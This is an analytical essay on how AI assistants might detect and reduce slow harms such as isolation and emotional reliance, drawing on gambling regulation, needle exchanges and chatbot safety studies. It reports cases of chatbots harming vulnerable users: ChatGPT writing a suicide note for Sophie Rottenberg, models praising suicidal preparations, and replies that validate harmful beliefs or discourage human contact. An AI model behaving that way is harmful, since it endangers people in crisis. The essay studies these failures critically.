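In 1997 Hurley, Jolley and Kaldor compared 81 cities worldwide. HIV prevalence among people who inject drugs fell by about 6 per cent a year in cities with needle exchanges and rose by about 6 per cent a year in cities without them. The cities may have differed in other ways, and nearly all the research on needle exchange is observational. Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled 12 studies and found about a third fewer HIV infections among people who used exchanges, though the margin of error just included no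 effect. In the six better studies the reduction was 58 per cent. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017) found that needle programmes worked best against hepatitis C when combined with substitutes such as methadone.

Staying in contact with people seems to matter too. In Seattle, Hagan and colleagues (2000) found that new visitors to a needle exchange were five times as likely to enter methadone treatment as people who had never used one. Some of the new visitors were probably closer to seeking treatment already, but the exchange gave them a place to ask about it.

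An assistant that followed this approach would try to make Teresa's evening conversations less harmful rather than end them. For example, it would ask what she thinks before advising her, and it wouldn't praise her for staying in. It would also avoid lecturing her every night, because that could drive her to a companion app that never does.

### Does harm reduction normalise harmful use?

Critics object that handing out needles leads people to think injecting is acceptable, so more of them do it or continue for longer. Supporters usually reply that researchers have looked for this effect and mostly not found it. Wodak and Cooney, in a 2004 review for the World Health Organization, found no convincing evidence that needle exchanges increased drug use.

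The economist Analisa Packham (2022) gives stronger support to the critics. She compared American counties before and after exchanges opened, and estimated that the exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18 per cent but increased opioid deaths. Fentanyl, a far more lethal opioid, was spreading at the time and may have reached the counties with new exchanges sooner. Still, her result is a reason to judge each programme by all its effects, not only the harm it targets.

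The objection is more serious for assistants because the company that sells the product also runs the harm reduction, whereas a needle exchange doesn't sell heroin. The company therefore has a motive to choose measures that reassure customers without reducing sales. Tobacco companies did this with "light" cigarettes, which many smokers chose instead of quitting and which turned out to be no safer. An assistant that says "I'm here to add to your life, not replace your friends" could have a similar effect if its behavior doesn't otherwise change. The reply to the critics therefore depends on measuring whether users are better off.

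### Motivational interviewing

The psychologist William Miller described motivational interviewing in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is meant for people with mixed feelings about changing. If a counsellor argues for change, such a person tends to argue against it and may talk herself into staying as she is, so the counsellor tries to let her make the case for change herself. *Effectiveness of two web-based cognitive bias modification interventions*, a trial protocol, describes the method as exploring the person's motives, resolving her ambivalence and building her confidence that she can change.

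A conversation has four stages, though the counsellor may return to an earlier one:

1. Engage. The counsellor listens, asks open questions and reflects back what the person seems to mean.
2. Focus. They agree on what to talk about.
3. Evoke. The counsellor asks why she might want to change, and picks up any reasons she gives. Before offering information, the counsellor asks permission, and afterwards asks what she makes of it.
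4. Plan. If she is ready, she decides what to do and when.

Suppose that one Thursday in June Teresa writes that she ought to go back to choir but can't face it. The assistant replies, "It sounds as if part of you misses it." She says it was the one evening when she didn't think about lorries. The assistant asks what else she liked, and she mentions walking to the bus afterwards with two of the altos. It asks if she would mind hearing something it has noticed, and she tells it to go ahead. "In April you told me you'd missed two rehearsals, and you haven't mentioned going since. You may have gone without telling me. What do you make of that?" She says she hasn't been, and it's been longer than she thought. The assistant asks, "Is there anything you'd like to do about it, or would you rather leave it for now?" She says she could text one of the altos and ask what they're singing. The assistant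 offers to help with the message, and she says she can manage that herself.

The assistant's last question gives her an easy way to end the subject, and it should let the matter drop if she takes it.

Motivational interviewing can become manipulative, since a counsellor who responds only to the reasons for change is steering the conversation. Steering is acceptable when a drinker has come for help with his drinking. But Teresa hasn't asked anyone for help getting back to choir, so the assistant should take her reasons for staying in as seriously as her reasons for going. Miller and Rollnick themselves advise counsellors to stay neutral on some decisions, such as whether to have children.

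The method has helped gamblers somewhat. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* cites a review by Yakovenko and colleagues, in which people treated this way gambled less often for up to a year but reduced their spending only immediately after treatment.

### What British gambling companies must do

An online casino has a complete record of what each customer bets, when and for how long, and it earns more when the customer loses more. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* sets out the rules for online operators in Britain. These rules are licence conditions, so a company that breaks them can be fined or lose its licence. Operators must monitor customers from the moment they open an account, act on signs of harm and evaluate whether the action helped. They must use at least seven kinds of indicator. The examples below come mostly from the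 Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), last updated in 2023.

| Indicator | What an operator might notice |
|---|---|
| Amount spent | High deposits compared with other customers |
| Pattern of spending | Binges, rising deposits, large sums on payday |
| Time spent | Longer sessions, gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic bets |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, requests for bonuses after a loss |
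| Use of management tools | Repeated time-outs, limits too high to matter |
| Account details | Failed deposits, many payment methods |

The response must match the number and strength of the indicators. The regulator's guidance gives examples at five levels:

1. Early: encourage the customer to use tools such as limits, and tell her what she has spent.
2. Medium: phone her, point her to support and limit direct marketing.
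3. Medium-strong: require her to set a spending limit, or show her fewer products.
4. Strong: stop direct marketing and new bonuses, and set a limit or a time-out for her.
5. Very strong: close the account.

Gambling operators must start with stronger action when the signs of harm are serious. They also need a procedure for customers at risk of suicide, including referral to the emergency services where necessary. If an automated system acts on strong indicators of harm, a person must review each case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision.

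Spending triggers a separate check under the Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check* rule. When a customer's deposits minus withdrawals exceed £150 in any 30 days, the operator must search public records for bankruptcies, court judgments over debt and similar signs, unless it has checked her within the past year. The threshold was £500 until February 2025. The operator must then weigh the result with everything else it knows about her, take proportionate action and record its reasons. A warning sign needn't mean that she has to stop gambling. The Gambling Commission suggests that helping her to gamble more safely may be appropriate, which amounts to harm reduction.

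In *Financial vulnerability checks*, a review for the regulator, Webster and Sutcliffe (2026) examine the first three months under the £500 threshold. Operators checked 7 per cent of active accounts on average, and 78 per cent of the results came back within ten minutes. Most operators found the information useful, but some may have overreacted to it. Webster and Sutcliffe remind operators that a single court judgment can concern a small or disputed bill and doesn't require them to freeze an account.

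Deeper assessments, using data from credit agencies, will follow in stages. According to the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), they will begin with customers of the largest operators who deposit more than £5,000 net in 24 hours, or £2,500 for higher-risk groups such as under-25s. Eventually the thresholds for people aged 25 and over will be £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. The 24-hour threshold would catch a binge and the 90-day threshold would catch steady spending that adds up, and a customer could trigger either without the other. Tupikova's *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (2026) reported that the regulator planned to confirm the starting date at the end of 2026.

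Two of gambling operators' existing duties would transfer to assistants quite easily. The first is the ban on sending marketing and new bonuses to customers who show strong signs of harm. An assistant's maker could similarly stop sending notifications that invite a heavily reliant user back, without commenting on her life. The second is the duty to check whether they are contacting enough customers. Operators must compare the number they contact with the number expected from the known rate of problem gambling, and should contact at least that many. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the closest figure for assistants, an estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But the estimate comes from OpenAI's own detection, so it would be a poor test of whether that detection misses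 people.

### Which gambling tools work

Pop-up messages are cheap and common. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, studied a website that interrupted players after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour. When the message only gave the number of games and asked whether to continue, one session in 150 ended there. A later version added that few people play so long, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that a break often helps. With that version, one session in 70 ended at the message. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, but with either message, play continued in about 99 sessions in 100.

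Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, are more positive. They pooled 18 studies and found a moderate short-term effect on behaviour, about half a standard deviation, but the results varied widely and many of the studies took place in laboratories. A later review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, calls the evidence on generic pop-ups mixed. In one study it covers, players who saw warnings while winning made fewer spins, but those who saw them while losing did not slow down. In another, messages that were negative or prompted self-evaluation were associated with more gambling.

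Mandatory breaks work a little better while they are in place. Norway's state gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some players to breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead. Players with longer breaks tended to stay away longer afterwards, but most of the effect disappeared once the experiment ended. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that they bet just as much when they returned.

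Personal contact has produced the most encouraging result. Norsk Tipping's staff phoned customers from the 0.5 per cent who had lost the most, asked them to guess their losses over the past year and offered to tell them the real figure. The calls used motivational interviewing and averaged six minutes. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports that expected losses fell over the next year by 30 per cent among customers who were called, 13 per cent among those sent a letter and 7 per cent among those not contacted. The comparison covers only the 596 matched trios, out of 1,003, in which the call and the letter both reached their recipients. People who answer such a call may be more ready to change than those who don't, so the true effect is probably smaller.

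Other personalised feedback has done less well. *Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder* (Smith, Free and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 trials, including the Norwegian one, and found only a small, statistically non-significant effect soon after the intervention.

Regulators like limits that customers set for themselves. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new slot players in Finland for 90 days. Of those asked during registration whether they wanted a deposit limit, 45 per cent set one, compared with 6.5 per cent of those who weren't asked. Yet the two groups lost similar amounts of money. Many players had barely played and may never have reached a limit, but Ivanova and colleagues found no benefit among the most active tenth either.

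Self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks companies to refuse her business, is the strictest limit, but people still get around it. In a Swedish survey, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, 38 per cent of people who had excluded themselves from all licensed gambling had gambled anyway. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports that people who breach self-exclusion typically use foreign sites outside the scheme. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a study in which only 13 per cent of people under lifetime bans did not gamble at all over about six years. Complete abstinence is a demanding standard, though, and someone who gambles twice a year instead of every night has gained a lot. Users interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reported major advantages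 despite the breaches.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT's break reminders resemble the slot-machine message. In 2025, OpenAI announced "gentle reminders" during long sessions, but its announcement did not include the session length that triggers one or any results. State laws that require reminders set fixed intervals of one or three hours. No published trial seems to have tested whether the reminders get users to stop, or whether they reduce loneliness.

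If similar messages from an AI assistant work about as well as the gambling messages, very few people will stop when they see one. A forced break might keep people away for longer. Slot players lose nothing of value in a 15-minute pause, but a forced break from an assistant could cut off someone who is describing a frightening night.

Time spent is also a worse guide to harm with an assistant than in a casino. The odds favour the house, so each extra hour on a slot machine has an expected cost. An hour with an assistant may do no harm, or may save a day's work. A timed reminder would interrupt a translator who spends four hours on a contract but miss a man who asks for ten minutes each night whether his wife is lying. Existing research on assistants is consistent with this, since people's reasons for using one predicted later problems better than how often they used it.

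Reminders are still modestly useful because some people lose track of time, and those who don't can dismiss the message in a second. The time of day may be more informative than the length of the session, since the highest-risk gamblers were much more likely to play overnight, according to the regulator's guidance. But a nurse on night shifts would get overnight reminders every week, so it is better to let users choose the hours when reminders appear.

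### Limits that users set in advance

A user who sets a limit tells the assistant what she wants before the moment when she may want something else. The assistant then has her own words to go on, instead of a guess about what she would endorse on reflection. She could choose, for example:

- a bedtime, after which the assistant suggests leaving anything that isn't urgent until morning;
- hints before answers in a subject she wants to learn;
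- a question about her own view whenever she brings it a decision;
- a date on which it asks whether she is still going to choir;
- a monthly summary of how she has used it, which only she can see.

Gambling rules offer a model for presenting these choices. Since October 2025, British operators have had to ask new customers about a financial limit before their first deposit (Williams, 2025, *Changes to customer-led tools*). Setting a limit is the default, and customers type their own figure into an empty box because a suggested amount might influence them. At least every six months, operators prompt customers with limits to review their accounts. An assistant could ask similar questions in the first week, before a habit has formed, and again some months later.

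Loosening a limit should take longer than tightening it. On the Finnish website, a lower limit took effect immediately, but a higher one took effect only after seven days. A week would be too long for a student with an exam tomorrow, but an assistant could wait until the next morning before removing a bedtime limit. Limits should never apply to crisis help.

A change to a limit can also be informative. In the Finnish trial, customers who raised or removed their limits lost more than those who kept them. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* found that people who chose higher loss limits in 2021 generally gambled more intensively in 2023. If Teresa moves her bedtime from eleven to one and then removes it, the assistant can ask why, though she might have started a later shift.

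Companies can undermine limits by enforcing them weakly. *What do they say they are doing*, a study of Swedish operators' plans, found that customers could often exceed a limit by saying they could afford to. Customers can also get around one company's limit by gambling with another. When the Swedish government imposed a weekly deposit limit during the pandemic, many high-spending customers of one operator went on to gamble elsewhere, according to *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*. Switching AI assistants is even easier, so limits on an assistant will mainly help people who want to stick to them.

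### Money is easier to count than loneliness

The £150 threshold works because every operator can calculate it in the same way. Operators use it to decide when to look at a customer, and public records then provide some independent evidence. It doesn't measure harm, since £150 is trivial to one customer and a week's food to another. An assistant has no comparable unit, because a hundred messages a week might come from a man who has stopped seeing his friends or from a woman planning a wedding. There are also no public records showing which users are isolated.

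The incentives differ too, since a casino profits directly from each loss. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks to an assistant all night may cost the company money, though the company still gains if she is too attached to cancel. Closing a gambling account takes away only a pastime, but a user who loses access to an assistant might lose her tutor, her translator and the only place where she talks about her depression.

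The most awkward difference is that an assistant's interventions are harder to evaluate. Norsk Tipping could see from its own accounts that customers lost less after a phone call, even if it couldn't see what they spent elsewhere. If an assistant asks Teresa about choir and her messages drop by half, the company can't tell from its records whether she is singing again or found the question intrusive and moved to another assistant.

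## Can an assistant recognise harm that is building up?

Assistants recognise most open statements of crisis, and software can identify some assistant statements that may make a slow harm worse. Nobody has shown that either can detect when a particular person is becoming isolated or dependent. Even when an assistant recognises danger, it can still reply badly.

### From one message to many conversations

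An assistant can often recognise an acute harm from one message, but seldom a slow one. A whole conversation also shows how things change over an hour or so. If a man asks ten times in one evening whether his wife is lying, the repetition reveals something that no single question would.

Changes in how someone uses the assistant, such as Teresa's rise from five chats a week to forty, are visible only across many conversations. Mitchell and colleagues list several effects that also have to be tracked this way. For example, dependence that displaces relationships with other people appears only with sustained use, and a detector that checks one session at a time can miss persuasion spread thinly over many sessions.

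Even a complete record covers only Teresa's use of the assistant. Li and colleagues separate three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse: the assistant's behaviour, such as repeatedly endorsing a belief; changes in use, such as a user asking for advice more often; and outcomes, such as a user becoming less satisfied with her friends. A company can count the first two automatically, but users usually have to report outcomes themselves, and Li and colleagues warn against treating automated labels as diagnoses. From Teresa's record, a company could conclude that she uses the assistant eight times as much as in January, but not that she is lonely.

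### Watching the assistant instead of the user

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft look for eight risky behaviours in the assistant's replies rather than judging the user. In four of them, the assistant claims to have consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions, as a person would. In the other four, it tells users that it needs them to stay, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with them whatever happens, or helps them invade someone else's privacy. One affectionate reply may be harmless, so the researchers propose adding up the detections over time.

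In their best detector, a statistical model that needs little computation scans every reply and passes the suspicious ones to a language model for a decision. On replies labelled by a person, the detector found 76 per cent of the risky behaviours, and 86 per cent of its detections were correct, averaged over the eight types. On a large collection of real conversations, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97 per cent, which makes checking every reply much more practical.

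These results are promising but limited. One person supplied all the human labels, and most of the replies came from prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In real conversations the researchers checked only replies that the detector had flagged, so they don't know how many it missed. Detections did cluster in a set of conversations about delusions, with several behaviours appearing together and continuing from one reply to the next. That supports counting them over time, though it doesn't show that the users with the highest counts came to harm.

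This kind of detector would flag an assistant telling Teresa that it missed her, but would find nothing in six months of polite, sensible answers about dinner. It can therefore help a company keep its assistant from contributing to harm, though it can't identify the users who are in trouble.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of three problems in a given week. It also compared an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version from August. "Compliance" in the table is the share of replies in difficult test conversations that an automated grader judged to follow OpenAI's policy.

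| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance, August version | Compliance, October version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.)

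With hundreds of millions of weekly users, even 0.07 per cent is several hundred thousand people. But OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of these rare conversations. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on real chat logs, recommends "healthy uncertainty" about such proportions because the automated tools behind them are imperfect. A weekly count is also badly suited to slow harm because it doesn't show whether a person had signs of attachment for one week or for a year.

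The compliance scores improved a great deal, partly because of how OpenAI chose the tests. In its system card addendum, OpenAI explains that it built the new tests for reliance and mental health around cases its existing models handled poorly. The August version was therefore bound to score badly, and a different model might have done better on those cases without being much better in general. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and estimates that in real traffic the update reduced undesired replies by 65 per cent for the first two problems and about 80 per cent for emotional reliance.

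Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated grader did. On emotional reliance, the failure rate measured by the grader fell from 50 per cent to 3 per cent, a reduction of about 94 per cent, while clinicians counted 42 per cent fewer undesired replies. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make the 97 per cent pass rate hard to take at face value.

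These tests also measure only how well a model responds once the problem is visible, such as when a user says she prefers it to real people. They don't measure whether the model would detect that a user has gradually stopped mentioning other people.

These results are best treated as a baseline from late 2025, because they don't cover GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model by May 2026. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it would make emotional reliance a standard test for future models.

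### Clinicians disagree about good replies

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were good, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so the clinicians shared a standard but applied it quite differently.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) found weaker agreement when 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies to simulated patients were. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same reply was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect, and between a clinician and an automated judge it was 0.49. The paper concludes that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as a second clinician's. That is fair, but matching a second clinician isn't a demanding standard when clinicians agree so little.

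Many of the simulated patients had serious problems, such as psychosis or mania. Clinicians would probably disagree more about whether an assistant should mention choir to Teresa. A company can still train its model to follow a written policy consistently, but a high compliance score doesn't show that the policy is right.

### What memory adds

An assistant with memory can compare a user's conversations in May with those in January, but it also has to judge when a memory is relevant and what the user is ready to hear.

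*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users based on 22 real people, who had donated at least six months of their chatbot histories. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that kept a memory of them. The test had three versions. In two of them, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through the sessions. The user never mentioned it again in one version and returned to it in the other, sometimes recovering, sometimes stuck and sometimes torn between progress and despair. The third version had no crisis and served as a comparison. With variations in tone and health knowledge, this produced 14,256 simulations.

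After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than it did over the same stretch of conversations without a crisis. The mismatch was mostly advice that came too early, especially for users whose recovery had stalled. This happened less when the user brought the crisis up again, but the assistant was just as likely to lag behind a user who was ready to move on. It rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, and more often left out things that clinicians expected, such as checking in later or planning a next step.

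Omissions like these are hard to catch by grading replies one at a time, because a reply about a spreadsheet can be good even if the assistant never asks about last week's crisis. The study used a single open model, Gemma 4, so a commercial assistant with a better memory might do better. Memories can also be wrong. When Min and colleagues used a language model to extract facts about people from their chat histories, reviewers judged about one in six of the facts unfaithful to the chats.

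### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory that personalises its replies. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

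The notes address a real weakness. Suppose a user says on Monday that he can't go on, and on Wednesday starts a new conversation with a question that would sound innocent from anyone else. If ChatGPT didn't know about Monday's message, it would have no reason to be careful.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, the score for safe replies improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's score improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the scores before and after, so an improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34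 for factual accuracy. The lower score for accuracy matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so OpenAI's system connects evidence across conversations only to detect acute harm. OpenAI may extend the method to biology or cybersecurity, but doesn't mention isolation or reliance. Nothing Teresa wrote would lead ChatGPT to create a summary. Summaries are also kept for a limited time, so one might have expired before a six-month pattern became clear. The objections to long-term monitoring make a good case for this restriction, but it means the summaries are not evidence that ChatGPT can recognise slow harm.

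### Testing assistants on simulated users

Researchers can't ethically let a suicidal person talk to an untested assistant to see what happens, so they have language models play the person instead.

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their simulated users one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or growing close to the chatbot. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with nine chatbots, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. An automated judge scored how concerning each reply was. The conversations fell into four patterns:

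- low risk throughout;
- gradual escalation, with replies becoming steadily more concerning;
- early escalation, with concerning replies soon after the first exchange and no recovery;
- recovery, with a rise in concern followed by a fall.

Concern rose faster with simulated mania and psychosis than with depression. But some of the rise came from the study's design, since the researchers told the simulated users to try to provoke a failure, and a conversation could end once the user had succeeded.

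A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about what a chatbot can do. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges. One early correction can therefore change the course of a conversation, at least with a simulated user. This supports starting with the lowest step of the intervention ladder, a change in how the assistant talks.

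In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm. They varied the people and circumstances to create 2,160 scenarios, which they ran with four models. Each scenario progressed through clinical stages from early signs to severe crisis. The first two stages accounted for 54.8 per cent of the replies that an automated grader judged harmful.

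That share partly reflects the fact that every scenario had early stages and only some had a fourth or fifth. The rates are a better guide, and they show the same pattern. GPT-5 made things worse in 20.8 per cent of its replies at the first stage and 6.9 per cent at the fourth. The models did better when people described symptoms openly than when distress showed only in their behaviour. In one scenario, a person heading towards suicide mentions putting household paperwork in order for a relative, and Google's Gemma 3 praises this as practical. The scenarios about addiction, which include growing dependence on a chatbot, were among the worst handled. In the early stages of these scenarios, models often chatted cheerfully and ignored the distress.

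Two features of the design make the models look worse than they might be in practice. The grader knew how each story was supposed to end, but the models didn't. The researchers also wrote the users' messages in advance, so each user got worse however well the model replied.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants that recognise a crisis also respond to it safely. The study used 960 conversations of 20 turns each between publicly available products and six simulated people who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The table gives the results for the four general-purpose assistants. A conversation counts as seriously harmful if it contains at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging human contact.

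| Assistant | Seriously harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |

Grok recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of its conversations, so failing to notice was not its main problem. Across the four assistants, the correlation between recognising a crisis and giving fewer harmful replies was only 0.165. Liao and colleagues conclude that the two "moved together" in general-purpose assistants, which is a stronger claim than that correlation supports. However, these assistants recognised the crisis so often that there was little variation to measure, so the true correlation may be higher. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika recognised fewer crises and had rates of serious harm between 76.7 and 92.5 per cent. They often listened without judgement but seldom referred anyone to help.

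### What simulations cannot show

A simulated user can't drop a hobby, lose a friend or turn down a job, so these studies measure the quality of an assistant's replies, not harm to people. The clinicians who read Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations mostly found them realistic, but a message can look realistic even if a real user would not continue the conversation as the simulation does. A real user may get bored, call her sister or switch to another assistant.

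Most of the tests are also short. Min and colleagues came closest to a real trajectory, with 60 sessions, but they were studying recovery from a crisis they had inserted. None of these studies follows a user like Teresa, who never has a crisis. The audits by Weilnhammer and colleagues and by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used models without the memory and extra safeguards of the finished products, so ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently in everyday use.

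These studies provide little evidence about needless interventions, which is their most serious gap for setting a threshold. Nearly all the simulated users were in trouble, so an assistant that treated everyone as a patient could score very well. Weilnhammer and colleagues included some healthy users, but only to check whether they received concerning replies, not whether the chatbot treated them as at risk without reason. OpenAI's check on everyday chats comes closer, but it measured which replies people preferred rather than how often ChatGPT was wrongly cautious.

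### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. According to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by NPR, she had mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. She told it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to the television station WKBW.

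Some of the warning signs built up slowly. That autumn she asked for a morning routine that would help her feel emotionally steady, and over the following months she kept asking about sleep, medication and her mental health. Many people ask such things while looking for work, and her parents, who saw her every day, at first blamed her anxiety on the job search. A system that tracked her conversations might have detected the decline, but it could easily have attributed it to the job search too.

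Other signs needed no tracking. She told ChatGPT she was having suicidal thoughts and asked it to write a suicide note. ChatGPT recognised the danger at least in part. It praised her courage and, despite her instructions, gave her a six-step list that included professional help and a crisis line number. It refused twice to write the note, then wrote it the third time she asked.

So ChatGPT failed mainly in how it responded. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. She would also have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist, who didn't know she was suicidal. ChatGPT could have asked about this too, and then offered to help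 Sophie find the words to tell her therapist or her parents. Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the long lists of advice easy to ignore.

OpenAI has since added features that might have helped. A safety summary could have carried Sophie's earlier disclosures into the conversation in which she asked for the note, giving ChatGPT more reason to keep refusing. Trusted Contact could have alerted someone, but only if she had switched it on, and a person who asks a chatbot to keep everything private may well leave it off. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users can also avoid the feature by opening a different account.

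Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter Sophie would have confided more in other people and might still be alive. Nobody can test that, and everyone who reads the log now does so with hindsight. Wilcox proposes that a trained person join such a conversation and ask what is going on. In Sophie's case, that wouldn't have required a new way to detect slow harm, because she had already told ChatGPT that she was thinking about suicide.

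## How could a threshold for slow harm be set?

To set a threshold, someone has to estimate how much an intervention helps a user who needs it, how much it harms one who doesn't, and how likely this user is to need it. Nobody has good figures for slow harm, but a calculation with invented numbers shows which figures matter most. A fairly weak suspicion can justify a gentle question if asking does some good, but contacting a relative requires far more certainty than any detector has been shown to provide.

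### Weighing the two mistakes

Let B be the net benefit of acting on a real case and C the cost of acting on a false one, measured in the same units. If the probability that the case is real is p, then acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

The rule is well established in research on medical decisions, although doctors haven't widely used it in practice. In the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone healthy (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). This is the same fraction with H in place of C. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat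 malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking Teresa whether she misses choir does 9 points of good if she is drifting into an isolation she would regret, and 1 point of harm if she isn't, because the question is mildly annoying. The assistant should ask her if the probability that she is drifting is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent. Now suppose the company considers phoning her sister, which might do 20 points of good if Teresa is in trouble. If she isn't, the call exposes her private life and may end her trust in the assistant, which does, say, 80 points of harm. The threshold is then 80/(20 + 80), or 80 per cent. The call needs eight times the probability that the question does, even though it would do more good if Teresa is in trouble.

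The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company that chooses any threshold makes a similar judgement, whether or not anyone writes it down. *VERA-MH* (2026), a scoring guide for mental health chatbots, rates a failure to recognise risk as having high potential for harm and a false flag as having low potential. That weighting is sensible for suicide, but for loneliness, where a miss is usually less serious, it would lead an assistant to ask people about their friends far too often.

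The 9 points for asking Teresa about choir depend on the question working. If it helps only one in ten of the people who need it, the average benefit is 0.9 points and the threshold rises from 10 to 53 per cent. If it helps nobody, asking is not justified at any probability. The assumption that the question works is largely untested and is the weakest part of the case for speaking up.

In April Teresa isn't yet isolated, so the assistant would be trying to prevent a harm rather than treat one. For such cases Djulbegovic and colleagues use a different threshold: the harm of the treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose the question does 1/200 as much harm as a year of isolation, and prevents one such year in ten. The assistant should then ask anyone whose risk is above 0.005/0.1, or 5 per cent. The question harms everyone who is asked it, including those who would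 have become isolated.

### How many flags are real?

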